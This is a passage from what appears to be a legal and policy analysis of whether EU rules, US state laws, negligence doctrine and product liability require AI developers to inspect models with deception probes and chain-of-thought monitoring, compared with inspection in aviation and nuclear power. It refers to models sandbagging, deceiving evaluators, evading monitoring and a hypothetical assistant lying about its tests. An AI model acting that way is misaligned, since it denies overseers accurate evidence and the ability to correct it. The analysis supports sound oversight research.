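Appendix 3, which sets quality standards for these evaluations, comes closer to requiring inspection. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The appendix suggests further training, different prompts and more computing time, none of which requires examining the model's activations. The first suggestion fits the evidence from the UK auditing game, where further training exposed Cedar after the probes had failed to convince the auditors.

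The same appendix requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model. "As appropriate", this includes activations, chains of thought, and gradients, which are numbers showing how a small change in one part of the model would affect its output. Signatories must normally also include independent outside evaluators and give them adequate access of the same kind. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. An evaluator who wants activations could get them under these provisions, but isn't obliged to use them.

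According to the glossary, an evaluation should be free from methodological flaws that could undermine its results. A signatory can show this with reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings", or with techniques that measure the model's ability to evade oversight. These are two of about a dozen possible kinds of evidence in the glossary, so a signatory could choose large samples and repeated tests instead.

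Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release and lists methods they must consider, though they may choose others. One listed method, for models whose weights are not public, is to monitor features that outsiders cannot see, "e.g. hidden chains-of-thought".

The same measure has a firmer rule on outside evaluators. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and must also provide the version with the fewest safety measures, in both cases with chains of thought where available. The main exemption is for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved one. This is the Code's clearest requirement about internal reasoning, and it would matter in practice because some developers show outsiders only a summary of their models' reasoning. But the rule does not oblige developers to read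 the chains of thought they share.

Measure 5.1 concerns safety mitigations, the steps a company takes to reduce risk. Its examples include removing training data that could make a model's chain of thought unfaithful, and "emerging" methods of "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning". Signatories can choose their mitigations here too, as long as these are appropriate and robust enough.

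The Code requires a signatory, before releasing a model, to send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, a report that includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. If the signatory ran a deception probe as part of those evaluations and saw high scores, it would have to include them. The report must also cover changes that matter to risk management more widely. One example in the Code is a chain of thought that has become harder for humans to read, so a signatory with a model like GPT-6 Astra would have good reason to report the change.

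### How a voluntary method could become an expected one

Suppose Halden has signed the Code and its model exceeds the computing threshold. In 2027, several independent teams show that a new kind of probe detects most models that sandbag and rarely flags those that don't. Halden's current tests for sandbagging don't include this probe.

By then the new probe would probably count as the state of the art under the Code's definition, even if only one or two companies used it. That could affect models already on sale. Signatories must update a model's safety report when they have grounds to believe that the report no longer justifies calling the risks acceptable. One possible ground is a development that "materially" improves the state of the art of evaluation methods. Halden would also normally have to update the report on its most capable model every six months if the model's abilities or behaviour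 had changed.

An updated report must rest on a full new risk assessment, in which Halden must use state-of-the-art techniques against deception. Halden would have to adopt the new probe or explain why it did not need to. It might show that a simpler method already rules out the risk, or that its own method gives equal or better results, which the Code treats as an advance in the state of the art. It might also argue that the probe is out of proportion to the risk or doesn't work on Halden's type of model.

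The AI Office could then ask for the justifications that Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep for any best-practice or state-of-the-art method they rely on. If the Office read in other companies' reports that they had found sandbagging with the new probe, it could ask Halden how its older tests could still be at the forefront. If the answer did not satisfy the Office, it could use its enforcement powers. At that point, Halden would need a good reason to omit a method that nobody had been obliged to use and that no legislature had voted on.

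Halden would be the first to decide whether the probe was state of the art, since it chooses its methods and writes the justification. The AI Office would review that decision, and the EU's courts could review the Office's. A harmonised standard that named the probe could settle the matter earlier, because most providers would probably rather follow it and be presumed compliant than argue with the Commission. Researchers and rival companies would supply much of the evidence but have no formal say.

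The AI Office may not be able to keep up with the research. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who chaired the Code's drafting warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They asked for a technical foresight unit and recommended that the Office issue guidance on complying with the Code as the field changed. Without guidance, companies might disagree for years about which methods the clause covers, and the most cautious would bear most of the cost.

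A developer could also cite Article 55 to argue against using a new method, because the article requires "standardised protocols" as well as state-of-the-art tools, and the newest methods have seldom been standardised. Halden could say it has no standard protocol to follow until experts agree how to fit the probe, choose its threshold and count its false alarms. That objection would be reasonable if only one laboratory had tested the probe, but weak if many had tested it in the same way.

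On present evidence, the clause is a stronger basis for requiring chain-of-thought monitoring than for requiring probes. The tests by Guan and colleagues support such monitoring, and OpenAI already uses it routinely. A company that tested an agent for misconduct without reading its available reasoning would have trouble arguing that its evaluation was at the forefront. The case for a general requirement to use deception probes is weaker, because the UK auditors had so much trouble interpreting them. This could change if more models become as hard to monitor as Astra.

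A state-of-the-art clause, unlike a duty to use existing tools, would bind both Halden and its rival, because the state of the art depends on the whole field. But if Halden built an excellent probe and kept it secret, outsiders might never learn that the state of the art had advanced.

### State laws and a White House accord

American rules rely more on publication than on a prescribed testing standard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, and takes account of recognised standards and industry-consensus best practices. It must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must publish a summary of its risk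 assessments with each new model.

SB 53 does not specify how a developer must test for any of this, so it permits inspection without requiring it. It could still bind a company that commits to inspection. If a developer's framework promised to monitor chains of thought for signs of deception and the company then stopped, California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty. A company that promised only behavioural tests would not face that risk. Because the law holds developers to their own commitments, lawyers might advise them to make fewer.

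SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The model's chain of thought may be the best evidence that it intended to mislead. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to read the chain of thought, so a company that inspects less of its models' reasoning may find fewer incidents to report.

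New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, it broadly follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It lets developers choose between behavioural testing and inspection.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for a yearly independent audit, which could bring more scrutiny than publication alone. How much more would depend on what the auditor examined and against what standard, which the word "audit" alone doesn't specify. An auditor who checked whether a company had followed its own framework would ask for monitoring records only if the framework promised monitoring, so the company could pass every year without anyone looking inside its model. An auditor who judged whether the company's methods were good enough would need an outside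 standard, and might well ask about a deception probe left unused.

The 2025 versions of two Californian bills dealt with who should check AI systems. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. These bodies could have made inspection a condition of certification, which would have given developers a legal reason to accept it. AB 1405 would have set up a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Those rules might have made auditors more trustworthy, but would not have specified which evidence an auditor must examine.

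President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company could ask its auditor to examine activations or chains of thought, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, so no one could sue a company under it for declining to do so.

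### Why a right to an explanation is different

Several laws entitle people to an explanation when a computer system helps to decide something important about them. As worded, these laws require less than an inspection of the system's reasoning, though it seems hard to explain a decision without knowing how the system reached it.

If a bank refuses a loan after an AI system scores the applicant as a poor risk, Article 86 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the applicant ask the bank to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the bank's decision were. The bank could answer that the score was the main factor, that a manager reviewed it, and that the main elements were two missed payments and a short employment history. It would not need to trace how the model produced the score, and might be unable to if it had bought the system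 from a supplier.

Article 86 formally applies from August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed only parts of another chapter. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules defining that category were postponed. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An AlgoSoc commentary argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect beside the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

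The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A circuit graph with hundreds of nodes would presumably be inadequate for the same reason.

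American credit law requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons that actually led to a refusal. This is the strongest argument that a right to an explanation leads to inspection, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that had no influence on its answer. But a lender can also investigate the true reasons from outside the model through behavioural testing, by changing one fact in the application, such as the missed payments, and seeing whether the score changes. For a single decision, this will often be easier to carry out and explain than an analysis of activations.

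These rights also serve a different purpose from inspection. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Once an organisation makes a decision about a person, it owes that person an explanation. An inspection for sandbagging or deception would have to begin before anyone was harmed. A bank could give every rejected applicant a truthful explanation while the model behind its system hid a dangerous ability from its developer, and no applicant would have a reason to ask about that ability.

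## Whether failing to look could already be negligence

A court can make a company pay damages for omitting a precaution that no statute requires. The injured person usually sues for negligence and must show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level of precaution expected of a reasonable firm) and thereby caused the harm. Judges and juries decide after the accident what that standard required. American courts developed the main tests in cases about tugboats, barges and an eye examination, all of which involved a failure to look or listen.

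### A missing radio and a missing eye test

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey and the last barge in each tow sank. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that ruled on who should pay, wrote in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that the weather was still fair when the tugs passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered.

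The ruling on the tugs, which Whitney's *Case brief* abridges for economics students, concerned their lack of working radios. A station at Arlington had forecast strengthening winds. One master who received the morning report put in to the breakwater, and three other tows followed him. The crews of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the forecast because the only radios on board were their own and did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done no worse than most of its competitors. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that the courts must decide what is required.

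Hand did not strictly need so broad a rule. He found no settled custom about radios, since some owners had them and some didn't, so he could simply say that those who did "were right, and the others too slack". Formally, he ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy, though later courts have cited the case as authority on negligence.

The barge owners also lost, and this less famous part of the ruling is closer to a duty to inspect. Hand saw no proof that they had examined the barges with due diligence. He called the examination of the pumps perfunctory and thought a proper one would have prevented the loss.

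Chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI already uses routinely, now looks much like the tug's radio. The comparison is weaker for deception probes. Hand described a suitable radio as cheap and reasonably reliable, and any captain could understand a forecast of strong winds, but the auditors in the UK sandbagging game had trouble trusting their probe scores.

The Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974) went further than Hand had, because this time the defendants had followed a custom of their whole profession. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. One of the doctors thought she had probably had it for ten years or longer. By the time they found it, she had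 only a small area of central vision left.

Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, since glaucoma affects only about 1 in 25,000 people in that age group. A jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed, held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, and ordered a new trial only on the amount of damages. The judges reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless and would certainly have revealed the disease in time to stop it. They also quoted Hand's point that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new and available devices.

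This reasoning is weak because it treats the test as certain. The majority wrote that the test involved no judgement. Justice Utter, who concurred for different reasons, called its results "definitive" but also explained that a high reading calls for further tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma. Suppose the pressure test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Doctors who tested 25,000 patients under 40 would find about one with glaucoma and send 1,250 healthy ones for more tests. The court did not consider those unnecessary tests. A court that ordered developers to search for rare flaws with a probe could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

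Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that tied medical negligence to the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the Supreme Court of Washington held that the *Helling* rule still applied. An earlier draft of the bill had said "practiced", and the judges thought "possessed" was broader and allowed the rule. Courts elsewhere have mostly declined to follow *Helling*, and many states still judge doctors largely by what their profession does.

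AI developers do not belong to a licensed profession with its own malpractice rules, so a court would more naturally start from *The T. J. Hooper*, under which common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Hand set out a general test in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which also concerned a failure to look. In January 1944, two men working from a tug in New York harbour failed to secure the lines of a barge, the *Anna C*. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour.

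The owner's duty, Hand wrote, depends on the probability that a barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if

B < P × L

Suppose that inspecting a model before release costs $5 million, and that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, so the inspection appears to be due. But this comparison assumes that inspection would prevent the harm every time. If e is the share of cases it would prevent, the test becomes

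B < e × P × L

Suppose expected losses are $10 million and an inspection tool costs $5 million. A developer who leaves the tool out is negligent if it would prevent 60% of cases, since it would save $6 million, but not if it would prevent only 30%, since it would save $3 million. With these invented numbers, the dividing line is 50%.

Hand made a similar allowance when he divided the damages for the *Anna C*. An attendant on board could not have stopped it breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored him, so its owner recovered in full for the collision. But the attendant could have called for help and saved it from sinking, so the owner bore a third of that loss.

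The duty therefore depends on evidence of how often inspection prevents harm, and detection is only part of that. If a probe flags 80% of dangerous models and the developer prevents the harm in three-quarters of those cases, e is 60%. If the developer prevents it in only a quarter, e is 20% and the developer no longer has a duty to inspect. Flaws that ordinary behavioural tests would have caught don't count towards e.

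Nobody has measured e for a commercial model, and the UK game was too small to give even a detection rate. This uncertainty favours developers for now, because the burden of proof normally falls on the claimant. A convincing validation study could change that for every developer whose models resemble the ones tested, including developers who took no part in the study.

The burden also differs between companies. Halden has already paid to build its deception probe, so if a run costs $50,000, the probe needs to prevent only 0.5% of cases to be worth using. Halden's rival would have to count the cost of building a probe, so its failure to look is easier to excuse. False alarms add to the burden for both. If the tool that prevents 60% of cases also caused needless delays costing $2 million on average, its total cost of $7 million would exceed the $6 million it saves.

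P, the probability of disaster, is the hardest number to agree on. If it is 1 in 500, even the weaker tool would save an expected $6 million, and failing to use it would be negligent under the formula. If it is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is $200,000, and even a perfect tool would not justify spending $5 million. Hand used the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief". He held only that, in a harbour that busy, the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight.

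### Not knowing, and choosing not to know

A developer that has no warning signs and no workable tool for inspecting its model will usually not be negligent for failing to look. A developer with reason to know of a problem can be negligent for failing to find out. Customer complaints or high probe scores on last year's version of the model might give it that reason. But some legal claims require actual knowledge, or something close to it. For those claims, it matters whether a company that deliberately avoided finding out is treated as having known.

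In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, as having known about a patent because it had wilfully blinded itself. Pentalpha had bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He did not find the French company's patent, and Pentalpha began selling to a company that supplied an American retailer.

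Wilful blindness requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, where the defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where the defendant should have known of such a risk but didn't. It rejected the lower court's looser test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk.

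Halden's failure to use its probe would not meet this standard by itself. Its managers might have thought the assistant was honest, or never thought about the probe. If its engineers had been nearly certain that the assistant was lying about its tests, and a manager had cancelled the probe run so that no record would exist, the case would look much more like Pentalpha's.

Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that how culpable it is may depend on why a person stays blind. Developers can have respectable reasons. A safety team might avoid using a probe routinely because repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its scores could teach it to pass the probe without becoming more honest.

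The philosopher Holly Smith examined the same problem in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know the danger, but would have known if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls this failure to keep up a "benighting act" and asks how far the blame for it extends to the harm he later does in ignorance. Two doctors may neglect the same journal, but only one may ever treat a baby who is harmed as a result.

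If blame belongs mainly to the benighting act, Halden's culpability depends on what it had reason to expect the probe to reveal when it decided not to run it. This fits Hand's test, which is also based on risks as they appeared before the accident. But under negligence law a company pays only if somebody is harmed, so Halden and an equally careless competitor could owe very different damages.

Directors have a separate duty to keep themselves informed. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that they must try in good faith to maintain a system that brings serious problems to the board's attention. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure. For years such claims almost never succeeded, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak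 that killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although management had received worrying test results.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so their shareholders could bring a similar claim after a serious accident. Such a claim would enforce a duty to inspect only indirectly, because *Caremark* requires a reporting system and leaves the choice of tests to the company. A board that regularly discussed the results of behavioural tests would probably have done enough. A board would be at greater risk if the company's interpretability researchers had repeatedly found signs of deception and had no way of telling the directors. Any damages would normally go to the company, since shareholders sue on its behalf, and people hurt in the accident would have to sue separately.

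### Liability without negligence in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products whether or not they were at fault, so some people injured by AI systems will not have to prove carelessness. Software counts as a product, and a recital treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

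Suppose an AI triage system tells a man with early signs of a stroke to wait until Monday, and he suffers brain damage. He must prove that the system was defective and caused his injury. But once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can take measures to protect trade secrets.

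Stored chains of thought and old probe results would presumably be covered. Under the recitals in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. An order to run a probe for the first time would seem to go further, because the results would be new evidence. A manufacturer that never inspected its system may therefore have less to hand over.

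If the manufacturer fails to disclose what the court orders, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Some of the AI Act's requirements could count as such rules. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but the case is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. One example in the recitals is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system".

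The injured man can therefore win without any interpretability evidence. The manufacturer may want some, because it is allowed to rebut any of these presumptions. A well-tested tool might help it show that the system had detected the signs of a stroke and that the wrong advice came from software the hospital added later.

The directive comes closest to penalising a failure to look in its state-of-knowledge defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the recitals, the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company itself knew. If a published probe could have revealed that the triage system recognised emergencies and failed to report them, the manufacturer could not defend itself by saying it had never run the probe. A probe that a competitor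 kept secret would probably not count as accessible.

The relevant knowledge can also include discoveries made after release, because the defence refers to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, which an AI company can usually do for years. However, ordinary behavioural tests will often be enough to defeat the defence. Anyone who tried the triage system on a few hundred realistic cases might discover that it missed strokes, without examining its activations. EU countries may restrict the defence or remove it for certain products, in which case the manufacturer is liable even for a defect that no one could have found.

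The directive would do little for Halden's customers. It compensates individuals for death, injury and damage to property or data, but excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses. A software company that lost a month's work to false test reports would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

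### Obstacles to a negligence claim

Causation may be hardest to prove. A claimant would have to show that inspection would have revealed the flaw, that the developer would have responded, and that the response would have prevented the injury. Hand could settle these points for the *Anna C* because the remedy was familiar and tugs with pumps were nearby. An AI developer could argue that it would have treated a high probe score as a false alarm, and the evidence on probes would make that believable.

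Claimants must usually show that the omitted precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Failing to use a probe that prevents 30% of cases could be negligent under Hand's test if the probe is cheap enough. But a claimant with no evidence beyond that figure would still lose, because the harm would probably have happened anyway. Some American states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, but courts have seldom extended this beyond medicine.

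If the developer still has the model's weights and a record of the inputs, an expert can run the probe after the accident and see whether it would have raised an alarm. The owners of a sunken barge could never have obtained this kind of evidence. The expert would have to use the probe and threshold that were available at the time, because it is easy to build a detector for a failure that is already known. Even a clear alarm would not show what the developer would have done in response.

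American law is also unsettled on whether software is a product. The question matters most for strict product liability, which doesn't require fault, because negligence claims can cover services as well as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Later that year Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. However AI is classified, American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, so Halden's customers could face the same difficulty in the United States as in Europe.

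Legal scholars disagree about how effective negligence law would be against AI developers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey of the research organisation RAND warn in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers who do not follow the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to lawsuits. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts would look for a specific precaution the developer should have taken, which is hard to identify when nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. He favours strict liability instead. A validated probe would partly answer his objection by giving the claimant a specific precaution to point to.

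Judges may still hesitate to order an inspection. In *Helling*, Justice Utter thought it illogical for judges without medical training to tell ophthalmologists that they had been unreasonable, and preferred to impose liability without fault. Hand's own court, the Second Circuit, did not always follow his lead. In *Poignant v. United States* (1955), a case about garbage chutes on ships, one judge complained that his colleagues seemed to require proof that comparable ships generally had chutes, and reminded them of Hand's ruling on the tugs without radios.

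A court would have to go into much more technical detail to choose a deception probe, a layer to read and a threshold than was needed to require a radio. It could far more easily find Halden negligent if the company's own release procedure had called for a probe run and somebody had skipped it.

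## How inspection duties work in aviation, nuclear power, pipelines and financial audit

In a negligence case, a judge or jury must decide after the accident what a careful firm would have examined. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power, gas transmission and company accounting have decided much of this in advance. Their rules cover what inspectors examine, what triggers the duty, how an inspection method gets approved, who inspects, and what must happen after a finding. Inspectors in all four fields have still missed serious problems, and several of the rules were introduced after those failures.

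| | Flight data (Europe) | Reactor vessels (US) | Gas transmission lines (US) | Company accounts (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | Recordings of routine flights | Welds, by ultrasound | Pipe walls and seams | Financial statements and internal controls |
| What triggers the duty | Operating aeroplanes above 27,000 kg | A repeating interval, typically ten years | A repeating interval, normally seven years at most near people | The end of each financial year |
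| How the method gains approval | The airline designs it under the regulator's oversight | Trials on test pieces with known flaws | Industry standards for tools and crews | Auditing standards and checks on audit firms |
| Who inspects | The airline | Specialists who have passed the trials | The operator or its contractor | Management, then an independent firm |
| What must follow a finding | Safety action within a reasonable time | Assessment or repair | Repair by a deadline, sometimes at reduced pressure | Correction or a public adverse opinion |

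### Recorded flights

An airliner records its speed, height, engine settings and many other values throughout every flight. In flight data monitoring, the airline analyses recordings from ordinary flights instead of waiting for an accident. Analysts look mainly for exceedances, which are departures from the limits in the flight manual, the airline's procedures or good airmanship. For example, the recording will show that a crew descended too fast, even if they landed safely and the passengers may have noticed nothing.

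ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, sets the international standard for flight data monitoring. As quoted in the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025), the standard covers aeroplanes with a certified take-off mass above 27,000 kg and some passenger aeroplanes above 15,000 kg. The European Union's rule uses the 27,000 kg threshold and has applied in all member states since October 2014, according to the training company Sassofia (2023). Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* requires an airline to maintain a monitoring programme that is "non-punitive" and protects the sources of the data. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* adds that the duty covers every aircraft above the threshold, so an airline can't monitor only the ones it expects to do well.

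The airline decides what to flag, starting from its own assessment of its most significant risks. The rule does not set a detection rate that the analysis must meet. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the airline's safety manager should assess each issue and pass it to the manager responsible, who should take "appropriate and practicable safety action" within a time that reflects the issue's severity.

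American airlines don't have to run a flight-data monitoring programme, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*. An airline that has one needs FAA approval only if it wants the legal protection in 14 CFR 13.401, which the agency created in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). The FAA may not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an approved plan that includes corrective action, and must give the FAA aggregate data. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also keeps the information that the agency receives from becoming public.

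Airlines had a financial reason to take part. An early FAA estimate was that a programme with 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million on fuel, engine maintenance and accidents. The main obstacle was managers' and pilots' fear that the FAA would use the data to punish them and that it would reach the press.

AI developers have a similar worry, since a high probe score could become evidence against them. A rule modelled on 13.401 would only partly relieve this worry, because that regulation restricts the FAA and doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. The rule would also need an exception for deliberate acts at least as broad as the American one. Otherwise a developer could discover that its model deceives people, release it anyway, and keep the regulator from using that finding.

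Flight data monitoring resembles reviewing an AI agent's action logs more than reading its reasoning. The closest cockpit equivalent to a chain of thought is the voice recording, which European rules generally bar airlines from using for routine monitoring without the crew's consent.

### The crack in United 232's engine

Airlines must also inspect their aircraft. Before United Airlines Flight 232, the airline's inspectors carried out the required inspection of the DC-10's tail engine but missed a defect in the fan disk, the heavy titanium hub that holds the large blades at the front of the engine. On 19 July 1989 the disk burst over Iowa. Its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, and the crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

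In its 1990 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to a brittle spot that had formed in the titanium during manufacture. Factory tests missed the spot, and a crack grew from it over 17 years of service.

United's maintenance programme called for a penetrant inspection of the disk during engine overhauls. A worker coats the disk with a fluorescent fluid that seeps into surface cracks, and an inspector looks for a glow under ultraviolet light. The last inspection was in April 1988, 760 flights before the accident. According to the NTSB, the crack was then about half an inch long at the surface and the inspector could have found it. Investigators also found chemical traces in the crack consistent with the fluid.

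In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB held that United had not adequately considered human limitations in its inspection and quality control. Workers may not have turned the hanging disk far enough to expose the part behind its support. The inspector may also have thought a crack there was unlikely.

United had a record of the inspection. A rule requiring Halden to run its deception probe would produce the same sort of record, whether or not anyone had looked properly at the scores. The danger is greatest when flaws are rare, because an inspector who has seen thousands of sound disks has little reason to expect a crack in the next one. After the accident, the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of similar disks, which gave inspectors a second method with different weaknesses.

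### Testing the inspectors of nuclear reactors

A reactor pressure vessel is the thick steel container around the nuclear fuel. Inspectors send ultrasound into its welds and look for echoes from cracks, but they can't cut open a working vessel to check their findings. *From PISC to Risk Informed Inspection* (Crutzen, Lemaitre and Fabbri, 1997) reports that until the 1970s there was little quantitative information on how well such inspections worked. In 1974 an international group began a series of trials, the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), to find out.

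The organisers put flaws into large pieces of steel, sent the pieces from team to team, and compared each team's report with the actual flaws. In the first trials, teams followed procedures based on Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code, and did rather poorly. In the much larger second series, PISC II, 50 teams from 15 countries spent two and a half years examining four steel assemblies containing 120 defects, according to Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*. The organisers then cut the assemblies open.

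One weakness was the threshold for recording an echo. Under the usual ASME procedure of the time, inspectors recorded an echo only if it reached 50% of a reference echo. With a 20% cut-off, teams detected more defects and correctly rejected more of the serious ones. But a component that had passed at 50% could show many new indications at 20%, and somebody would have to evaluate them all. Crutzen suggests that inspectors may have to reserve the higher sensitivity for the areas that matter most to the vessel's strength, such as the steel near its inner surface.

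Procedures that combined standard and advanced techniques came close to perfect detection. They used mechanical scanners, and processing the results usually took a team of highly qualified scientists several weeks. One team, which routinely inspected reactors up to 20 times a year, scanned an assembly in less than an hour and still did well.

Measuring defects was harder than finding them. Inspectors tended to underestimate the size of the largest defects near the inner surface, which were among the most dangerous. In one assembly, the best procedures rejected every serious defect only after the organisers added a safety margin of 3 to 6 mm to the sizes the teams reported.

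Smooth, sharp cracks like those caused by metal fatigue were the hardest to find. Inspectors set up their equipment using steel blocks with bulkier defects, so success on a block did not show that an inspector could find a fatigue crack. Some teams had worked mainly with artificial defects and, Crutzen reports, often did not believe their own instruments' readings. The auditors in the UK sandbagging game had the same trouble with their probes.

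These results are limited because most of the defects were artificial and most teams worked in laboratories rather than beside a reactor. Crutzen therefore called for further trials with real defects and for regular checks even on procedures that had performed well.

PISC changed how the industry approves an inspection method. Older codes prescribed the procedure in detail, and Crutzen and colleagues point out that this made it difficult to introduce a better one. The supplier of a new procedure first had to convince the regulator that it was at least as good as the old one. Appendix VIII, which ASME added to Section XI in 1989–90, requires a performance test instead. Candidates examine test pieces without knowing where the flaws are, and they must find enough of them without flagging too much sound steel. The equipment and the written procedure must also pass.

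*Evaluation on the Feasibility of Using Ultrasonic Testing of Reactor Pressure Vessel* (Sullivan and Anderson, 2014) describes a statistical reanalysis of the PISC II data, in which American researchers compared the teams' results with the new requirements. Performance varied greatly between teams, and the new detection test would have screened out the poor performers. Only teams with special techniques would have had a high chance of passing the test for flaws near the vessel's inner lining. The teams' techniques for measuring the size of flaws would not have met the new requirements.

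The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the parts of Appendix VIII that cover vessel welds compulsory from 22 November 2001, 27 years after PISC began.

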